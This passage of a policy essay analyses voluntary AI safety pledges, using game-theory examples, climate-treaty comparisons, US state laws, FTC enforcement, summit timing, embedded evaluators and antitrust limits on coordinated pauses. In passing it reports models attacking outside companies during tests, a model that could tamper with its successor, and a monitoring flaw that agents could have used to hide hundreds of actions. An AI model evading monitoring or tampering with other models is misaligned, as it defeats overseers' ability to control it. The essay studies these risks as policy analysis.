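Supporters give the Paris Agreement a good share of the credit for lower warming projections. UNEP says it played a key role in lowering them and in spurring renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Bill Hare, who runs the think tank Climate Analytics, argues in e-mc2.gr's *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action* that the agreement "helped steer countries' policies and public expectations". Some evidence supports this view. Global emissions grew by 1.7%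 a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that. UNEP also reviewed more than 220 climate policies and found that many had cut emissions, according to Scripps News' *UN report calls out US emissions* (2026).

Sceptics answer that much of the change would have come anyway. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations* points out that China accounted for 89% of the growth in world coal use between 1990 and 2011. By 2014 it had almost stopped increasing its coal use because of severe smog in its cities, and it then wrote the slowdown into its Paris pledge. Measuring the agreement against forecasts made before the slowdown therefore overstates its effect. On this view, China did what a developer does when it pledges a report its board has already approved.

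Technology is the other rival explanation. Since 2015, the world's renewable capacity has grown three times as fast as forecasters expected, and solar power seven times as fast. The Nation's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* attributes the 2025 drop in projected warming to solar panels and electric vehicles, and does not mention pledges.

The effects of policy and technology are hard to separate because policy helped to produce the technology. Solar panels became cheap partly because governments subsidised them for years, though some of the most important subsidies, such as Germany's, began long before the Paris Agreement. The finding that climate policies cut emissions does not show that governments adopted them because of a pledge. And since nearly every country joined the agreement, researchers have no comparable group of non-members. According to UNEP's summary, as reposted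 in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), 63 countries cut their emissions over the past decade and 124 increased them. Almost all the countries in both groups had made pledges.

The American case is also inconclusive. Emissions rose while the country was leaving, but the government was also keeping coal plants open and ending tax credits for solar and wind, and it would probably have done both even if the country had stayed.

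Most likely, the agreement gave governments a regular reason to write down a plan and defend it, and falling costs were the main reason the plans were achievable. In the five-player game, if a unit of safety work cost Corvane 0.3 instead of 1, Corvane would earn 0.4 from each unit it contributed and would contribute everything without any pledge. In Harstad's formula, cheaper technology means a smaller *β* and so a larger pledge. Pledges can rise steadily under a ratchet while costs are falling, and it is hard to tell from outside how much of the rise the ratchet causes.

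Where costs stay high, parties need another reason to pledge more. Economists have proposed two, and both change what a party gains by pledging little.

### "I will if you will"

In *Global Carbon Pricing* (2017), Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argue that negotiators should replace separate pledges with a common one that each party accepts only if the others do ("I will if you will").

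In the simplest version, each of the five developers names a number from 0 to 10, and all five then contribute the lowest number named. If that number is *m*, each developer's payoff is 10 − *m* + 0.4 × 5*m*, or 10 + *m*. Corvane now gains 1 for each unit by which the common level rises. Raising its own number helps Corvane if that number is the lowest and makes no difference otherwise. No developer can ever lose by naming 10, so all five contribute everything and each gets 20.

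The rule also removes the incentive to contribute less than rivals in order to win the prize. Under separate pledges, Corvane could win it by contributing 9 while the others gave 10. Now if Corvane names 9, everyone contributes 9, and its chance of winning is still one in five. A developer that fears losing a race can accept a rule that slows it down as long as its rivals must slow down by the same amount.

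Conditional bargaining has been tried before. In the Kyoto negotiations, the United States accepted a 7% cut in emissions, much more than it had wanted, because others were making concessions too. But it never ratified the protocol, so conditional bargaining led it to pledge more but didn't ensure that it would keep the pledge.

The conditions also have to be precise. In 2009 the European Union offered to raise its 2020 target for emission cuts from 20% to 30% if other developed countries made comparable cuts. Nobody had defined "comparable", and the EU never formally raised the target. Cramton and colleagues prefer a carbon price to a list of national emission cuts partly for this reason, since a price is a single number that every country can apply.

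Everyone must also be able to see what the others do. If Corvane could agree to 10 and secretly contribute 9, it would gain 8.6, as before. Safety work inside a company is much harder to see than a carbon price, which is at least written into law.

The more awkward problem is that the least willing party sets the level for everybody. Suppose Telmark thinks accidents are unlikely and values each unit of safety work at only 0.1. Under the common rule, it would give up 1 for each unit and get back 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so it names zero and nobody contributes anything.

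The others could go ahead without it. In the game with no prize, three developers are enough, because each would contribute 10 and get back 0.4 × 30 = 12, more than the 10 it would have if nobody contributed. With the prize, the three would still get 12, since only the two outsiders could win it. But each would also get 12 on average if nobody contributed, so cooperating is worthwhile only with a fourth member. Rivalry therefore increases the number of parties that have to agree before a conditional pledge is worth making.

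Some AI developers have attached conditions to their promises to pause. These conditions excuse a company from pausing if a rival goes ahead, but don't require it to do more if rivals hold back.

### Benefits for members only

The second remedy is to reserve a benefit for parties that contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg explain why this is difficult in climate agreements. No one can keep a country from enjoying a cooler climate that other countries have paid for, so members have to offer a different benefit, such as shared technology or better terms of trade. In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed one version, a climate club whose members would put a tariff on imports from non-members.

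In the five-player game, the benefit has to be worth more than Corvane would gain by contributing nothing, which is 6 without the prize and 14 with it. Few clubs could offer a benefit worth 14, but they might not need to. If members could also stop outsiders from winning the prize, for instance by keeping their products out of the largest markets, Corvane would get 26 by staying out and 22 by contributing, so a benefit worth slightly more than 4 would bring it in. The most useful thing a club can control is therefore access to whatever the parties are racing for.

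Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, argues that the main value of membership benefits may be that they let members choose a stricter procedure without losing too many of the group, although people usually recommend them as a way to get more parties to join. In the earlier example, a club with large enough benefits could keep all five parties and still have each pledge 4.

A country that excludes outsiders by putting tariffs on them raises prices for its own consumers, and the outsiders may retaliate. If members are unlikely to go through with the exclusion, nobody will join to avoid it. The benefits of membership must also depend on what members do, not only on whether they join, as the American chemical industry's experience shows.

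### Joining for cover

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and after the leak public trust in the whole chemical industry fell. A few years later the American chemical manufacturers' association created Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety. In its first years the programme had no outside inspections and no explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

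Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions figures that American factories must report to the government. They found that dirtier companies were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved no faster than non-members, and if anything more slowly.

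This is what one would expect if some members had joined to hide poor records. A company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining a respected programme, because membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell it from a careful company. The slow improvement counts against a kinder explanation of the first finding, that big polluters joined because they were under the most pressure to change and meant to do so. King and Lenox studied only one industry, and their comparison cannot show that the programme made any company worse. But their results don't support the idea that promises and respectable peers are enough to make companies improve.

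Suppose every developer that signs a safety charter in the five-player game gets a badge worth 2. All five will sign and none will contribute, since Corvane, for example, can take the badge and still keep its 10 units. At Seoul, too, a company could get on the list just by signing, whether or not it later published a framework. If developers got the badge only after an inspector confirmed their contributions, it would have to be worth more than 6 to make them contribute, and it would be no use to companies that wanted it to hide their failure to do so.

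## From pledges to laws and standing institutions

Supporters of voluntary pledges often answer the free-rider problem by saying that a pledge is only a first stage. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a cycle in which companies promise something, work out how to do it and make it normal practice. If too few follow, a government then makes it compulsory. If the cycle works, it matters less that six signatories of the Seoul commitments published no safety framework, because a legislature can later require one. Critics instead expect a pledge to give a government a reason to put off legislating.

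Since 2023, governments have built testing institutes and passed laws that cover much of what the companies promised. Lawyers have also argued that a company can be liable for breaking a public promise, even where no AI law applies.

### The institutes and their network

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. By autumn 2024 Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had them too, and Brookings called the institutes the most concrete outcome of the Bletchley process. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed a separate statement committing them to an international network of these institutes. The institutes began to share work, and the British one released Inspect, free software for testing what models can do.

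Velasco and colleagues count the institutes among the summits' achievements, but the British and American governments would probably each have set up a testing body anyway. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had created months before Bletchley. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that gave the American institute much of its work. The network is less likely to have formed without the summits, since governments agreed on it at one.

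The institutes' names and remits have since changed. In February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris statement, the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or free speech. That June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with a remit that includes looking for security risks in foreign AI systems. The network later dropped "safety" from its name too. Both institutes still test whether AI systems can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so severe risks have lost less attention than the new names suggest.

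CAISI's testing agreements have lasted better than the summits' language on risk. The American institute signed two of the five in 2024 under President Biden and the other three in May 2026 under President Trump, whose government had refused to sign the Paris summit declaration. Unlike a declaration, an office with staff and a budget can keep working when leaders lose interest in the subject. But the agreements are voluntary too, and CAISI has no power to delay a release, so the summits' most durable product still depends on the companies' consent.

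### Which promises became duties

The safety framework has gone further into law than any other part of the Seoul text. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among lawmakers on requiring developers to write and publish one, even as international meetings have turned to investment and adoption.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to do this. Developers can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but they must then satisfy the Act by other means.

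California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year. It targets catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly identical definitions and requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

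| | EU code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul promise: publish a framework | Give it to the EU's AI Office | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it |
| Seoul promise: stop if risks are too high | Yes | Only if the company's framework includes it | Only if the company's framework includes it | Only if the company's framework includes it |
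| Seoul promise: explain how outsiders are involved | Use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Describe their role | Describe their role | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Not promised at Seoul: report serious incidents | In 2 to 15 days | In 15 days | In 72 hours | In 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general |
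| Maximum penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Applies from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |

In December 2026, the EU and Californian rules are in force, and the other two laws take effect within weeks.

The laws close several gaps in the pledges. They apply to large developers, including those that signed nothing at Seoul. California requires developers to publish a report on a new model by the day they deploy it. Google's three-week delay in publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have broken that rule, unless Google could show that its "experimental" public release was mainly a test. A developer that changes its framework must also publish its reasons within 30 days, so California's attorney general could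 now act on unexplained changes like those that Stelling and colleagues found at xAI and Google DeepMind.

The Seoul text also left open whether a company "deploys" a model it uses only internally. The Illinois law requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). This may prove one of the more useful clauses, given that models attacked outside companies during tests over the summer.

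Illinois requires independent audits, which neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California partly narrowed this gap in October 2026, when it enacted a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for employees' concerns and give monthly updates to anyone who raises one.

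None of the three states turned the promise to stop, the strongest in the Seoul text, into a separate duty. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version, amended at the governor's request, lacks the ban. A company that keeps a promise to stop in its framework has to follow it, but it can delete the promise and explain why.

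Making companies follow their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose Corvane promises ten outside tests and runs only six. California could now fine it. If its rival Telmark promises two and runs both, it has complied, although its models get less testing. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the main duties cover.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that legislators had little choice but to build on companies' own promises, because they could pass only what fitted the industry's existing approach. Both views can be right. The pledges made the laws easier to pass, but the laws kept the pledges' main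 weakness by leaving each company largely to decide how much risk is too much.

### What would have come without the summits

The EU's duty to manage systemic risk was agreed before the Seoul summit. Negotiators had settled the AI Act by December 2023, and EU governments gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. The summit could still influence the code, which experts drafted later, and Velasco and colleagues write in their memo that the code built on the summit commitments. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the memo, also helped lead the drafting, so they were in a position to know, though they also had reason to think well of the summits. The memo is the best evidence that the Seoul text directly influenced a legal instrument.

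California's legislative effort also began before the Seoul summit. In February 2024, a state senator introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to write safety plans and exposed them to more liability. Newsom vetoed it that September. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills emphasized transparency more and liability less, partly in response to the controversy. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as the end of a years-long lobbying battle.

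Company practice did influence SB 53. In its opening findings, California's legislators noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. This is close to Wildeford's cycle, in which uneven delivery on pledges becomes the argument for a law. But the first three frameworks predate the Seoul summit. The summit brought in perhaps six to nine more, which made it easier to call frameworks normal practice.

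Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its drafters modelled it on the Californian and New York legislation, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026). At the signing, Pritzker complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar.

McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the threshold of 10^26 operations to Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above that threshold to report to the government. The order came three months after the first White House pledges, when officials had said they were working on it. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the threshold remains in state law.

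Without the summits, the EU would still have had its duty, and California would probably still have had some kind of law. The code might have looked different, and fewer companies would have had frameworks for legislators to point to. This is a guess, but the dates show that Seoul didn't start the process.

### When a broken promise is a deception

A company can sometimes face legal action for breaking a voluntary pledge even where no AI law exists. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. "Material" roughly means that it could affect the consumer's choice.

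The fullest argument that this covers AI pledges is Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, a law firm's analysis that appeared four days after the first White House commitments of 2023. It runs as follows:

1. The companies made their promises in public, and several repeated them on their own websites.
2. The FTC can act against a company that makes a promise to consumers and fails to keep it, wherever the promise appears. This includes a promise to follow voluntary principles.
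3. The FTC judges a promise by the overall impression it makes on an ordinary person, so vague wording does not always protect a company.
4. Some of the promises, such as testing models and reporting their limits, were specific enough to enforce at once.

The FTC has already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow the rules of Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary schemes for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It has also challenged companies that claimed to follow the advertising industry's own code.

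The usual remedy is an order to stop the deception, often with years of reporting to the FTC. A first offence under the general ban does not normally bring a fine, but breaking the order does. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million over misleading privacy assurances to users of Apple's Safari browser because it was already under an order from an earlier case. A developer that broke a safety pledge could therefore expect supervision first, and a fine only if it repeated the deception.

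The FTC can also reverse its own decisions. In December 2025 its two remaining commissioners set aside an order against Rytr, whose AI service could write fake customer reviews. Mintz's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy* (2026) reports that they cited the White House's AI Action Plan. But Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* finds that the agency still pursues companies that make false claims about what their AI can do. Pursuing false claims about safety would be a natural extension. State attorneys general have almost the same powers under their own consumer laws, and they do not answer to the White House.

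Much of the wording of the White House Accord of September 2026 would be hard to use in a deception case. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" have four layers of controls. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies notes that nobody can prove such words false. The same official found the word "will" only where the companies agree to meet regularly. But near the end, in the text that The Western Journal quotes, the signatories add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". A consumer could reasonably take that to mean that the controls exist or are being put in place.

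The later dates come from a government statement, so they help less than they seem to. If Corvane had signed the accord but had no auditor by February, the FTC would first have to show that Corvane itself had led consumers to expect one. If Corvane had written on its website that an independent auditor checks its models, the case would be straightforward, though the FTC would still have to show that the claim mattered to customers. That is easier to show for a bank buying a coding agent than for someone who wants help with a recipe.

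The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* adds that the agency is looking at how the companies disclosed and contained incidents with their agents. Kelley Drye wrote in 2023 that the FTC would probably enforce the pledges, and this investigation may be the first real test of that prediction.

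California's SB 53 bars a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it follows its framework. To enforce this, the attorney general does not need to identify a consumer who was misled.

People harmed by a model may also be able to use a pledge in a negligence case. Wildeford argues that courts can treat industry best practice, which often starts as a voluntary commitment, as a measure of reasonable care. But victims can seek compensation only after they have been hurt, and they must show that the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm. That would be far too late for a catastrophe, although the prospect of paying damages might make a developer more careful beforehand.

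### Pledges as a reason to wait

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is the clearest recent case of a government choosing to keep its approach voluntary. Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026) reports that concern about Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order. Anthropic had held the model back because it could expose weaknesses in critical computer systems.

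White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, gave officials 60 days to design a scheme with these steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
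3. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for instance, can repair their systems early.

Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to partners, which may come before the public release that press reports often gave as the endpoint. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered one day would be within the terms. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed that draft after inviting AI executives to the signing.

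The order also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Officials were worried enough to set up classified tests, but they let each developer decide whether to take part. Two and a half years earlier, at Bletchley Park, four major developers had agreed to give governments access to models before release. The order added a process and a stronger agency to that promise but kept it voluntary.

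The accord followed the same approach. Its signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law as the technology develops, which Crowell & Moring took to mean that they did not support legislating now. AI Central points out that the same companies had called for binding federal oversight in September. It suspects them of writing future rules that they already satisfy and smaller rivals don't. This is a commentator's interpretation, but it fits the accord's content, since leading developers already had safety teams and outside evaluations.

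An Illinois bill shows more directly how a pledge could weaken the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February 2026 and separate from SB 315, would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's safety requirements or by reaching a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Under such a law, a company could gain legal protection by signing a voluntary agreement, and people harmed by its carelessness could lose the right to compensation.

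It is less clear that pledges have delayed laws that would otherwise have passed. The Trump administration opposed state AI laws well before the accord. In December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring public safety plans, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The administration already opposed regulation without a pledge, and the accord instead gave it something to offer voters. The pledges also did not stop California, New York or Illinois from passing AI laws.

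Congress could still override the states. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, includes federal provisions for internal risk management and independent evaluation. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the subjects that state laws took over from the pledges. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that her Republican co-author has not agreed to the changes.

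Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* casts doubt on whether Trump would sign such a law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that Trahan's version would also require somebody to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. That decision could determine whether Illinois's audits, which do not start until 2028, ever take place.

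## What would have to change for frontier AI

Outside the EU and a few American states, pledges will remain the main check on frontier developers until more legislatures act. Many of the pledges' weaknesses come from their design, which governments and companies could change without a new law.

### Summits that come too slowly

The gap between AI summits has grown from about six months to sixteen, while AI progress has sped up. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubles roughly every four months. That rate is at the fast end of the UN scientific panel's range. At that pace, task length would double four times in the sixteen months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits.

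Other estimates of the doubling time differ considerably. Bello (2026), in *The Future of Life Institute Recommendations for the AI Impact Summit*, still used seven months, from a 2025 METR report. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated 89 days for the period since 2024. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would grow between summits at each rate.

| Doubling time | Over 6½ months | Over 12 months | Over 16 months |
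|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 4 months | 3 times | 8 times | 16 times |
| 89 days | 5 times | 17 times | 44 times |

These figures are all uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring. In March, METR also corrected an error, and the correction lowered recent results by up to 20%. Its main measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is not good enough for most jobs. A model that can handle tasks sixteen times as long is also not sixteen times as dangerous. But even at the slowest rate in the table, task length would grow fivefold between a promise made in New Delhi and the first summit that could review it.

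Bello asked the Indian hosts for shorter, regular intervals because an annual meeting might not be enough. The next interval got longer. If governments wanted no more than one doubling between summits, at the four-month rate they would have to meet three times a year, and few heads of government would come. It would be more realistic to keep the leaders' summits as they are and have a small group of officials and testers meet whenever something important happens. Three kinds of event could trigger such a review:

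- **A new capability level.** A model passes an agreed test, for instance by breaking into a defended network without help. This is the trigger closest to the danger, but a developer that would rather not know can run fewer tests.
- **A serious incident.** Outsiders often find out about these, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. The review then comes after the harm.
- **A large training run.** Officials can define one as a number of computing operations, and it happens before the finished model exists. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do.

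The developer would report the event within days. The group would meet within about two weeks to examine the evidence and advise the developer and its rivals. If this arrangement had existed in July, officials could have met about the Hugging Face attack in August, when the next summit was still ten months away.

Event-triggered review needs permanent staff, which the summit series has never had, and some alarms would be false. The main objection is that developers hold most of the evidence about capabilities and training runs, so they could avoid a review by withholding it. That is a good reason to have several triggers, since an incident may still expose a company that hides a test result.

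### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides how much risk is too much. The obvious remedy is a common minimum standard that companies could exceed. In an example from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, if a model can exploit software flaws by itself at a given success rate, its developer must obtain certain safety certifications before developing or deploying it further.

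Government testing institutes would be best suited to write such a list, because they can use classified information about weapons and don't sell models. They could start with hacking, which testers can measure fairly well, and add biological weapons as the tests improve. This would take years of technical work, and governments would have to agree on the results.

The main objection to a common minimum is that companies with stricter limits might relax them to match it, and some probably would. But several companies have already weakened their frameworks without a common minimum, and having one would at least set a known limit on how far they could go.

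The pledges should also cover training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model that a company uses internally could tamper with its successor long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everywhere the model runs.

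Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but the argument also has independent support. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher into OpenAI for three weeks from late July. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. No test of the finished model would have revealed it. The drawback of this kind of review is that outsiders are in the building while a company does its most secret work.

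### Promises that depend on rivals

The conditions some companies have attached to their promises to pause give them only reasons not to pause. Several proposals in 2026 called instead for a coordinated slowdown.

In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

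In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not propose a halt. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised to match the first step, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but neither man endorsed the whole plan (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*).

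| Proposal | Who else has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's offer to slow or pause | Other frontier developers, verifiably | No joint slowdown, but Anthropic has delayed some work alone |
| Employees' statement | US government | President Trump has rejected a slowdown |
| Amodei's step 1, embedded evaluators | Nobody | METR staff are working inside Anthropic |
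| OpenAI's promise to match step 1 | Anthropic, which had already committed | Four assessors have agreements, with narrower access |
| Step 2, coordination between companies | Rivals, and governments for legal protection | Three companies have discussed safety, without announcing common limits |
| Step 3, global coordination | The US and Chinese governments | Both have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel |

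The companies have moved furthest on the steps they could take alone. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but concludes that they fall short of what Altman promised. Given these terms, he is right, because assessors who can speak only to approved staff do not have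 the access an employee has.

There has been less slowing down. METR estimated in a November report that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Much of the period METR studied came after Amodei's call to slow down. The Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept releasing frontier models since September.

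On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it had postponed training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that the company delayed the internal use of a frontier model and plans to move another 100 employees to safety work. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. If task length doubles every four months, 14 days is about a ninth of the doubling period, while 60 to 90 days is between half and three quarters of it.

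These delays put Anthropic at some disadvantage, and it did not wait for its rivals. But they are short, and the gap between 14 days and 60 probably reflects roughly how long a leading company thinks it can delay alone. To get the longer wait without a law, companies would have to promise to slow down on the condition that others do too. The main objection is that each company can then wait for another to go first. A deadline for joining would help, and so would a rule that the pledge takes effect once most of the leading companies have signed.

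### What antitrust law allows

Promises between rivals also carry legal risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

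Good intentions might not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger public safety. In *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Loupia (2026) recalls that the EU fined carmakers for agreeing not to do better than the emission rules required. Unlike the carmakers, AI developers would be agreeing to do more for the public, but both cases involve rivals promising to hold back a technology.

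The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it and tells its rivals, who pause work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is low because the companies have no agreement. If they sign an agreement to pause, the risk is high. Separate contracts with the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. A pause needs commitment, notice and verification to work, and a plaintiff would use these same features to prove that an agreement exists.

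ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that by 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, plaintiffs had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development that might harm paying subscribers. Defendants who lose such cases may have to pay triple damages.

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. According to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, OpenAI's chief lobbyist did not think the companies needed a waiver to talk about safety. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to a few companies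 writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

Most of this disagreement disappears when talking about safety is separated from limiting output. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that American agencies said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyber threats, and that companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. Neither route clearly covers an agreement about how fast to develop models or when to release them. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop at a given threshold, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Without such a law, each company could make its promise to a government instead of to its rivals.

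### Checking without giving away secrets

Companies fear that outsiders will carry their methods to competitors. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes Anthropic's arrangement with METR, which deals with this fear fairly well. The evaluators work on company hardware and cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly dispute a removal without revealing what was removed.

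On terms like these, a reviewer could publish most of the information needed to check a pledge without showing rivals how to train a better model. The reviewer could report whether the company ran a test, on which version and date, whether the result crossed a threshold, and whether staff followed the rules afterwards.

The rate of progress is harder to report. METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its finding that the company's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

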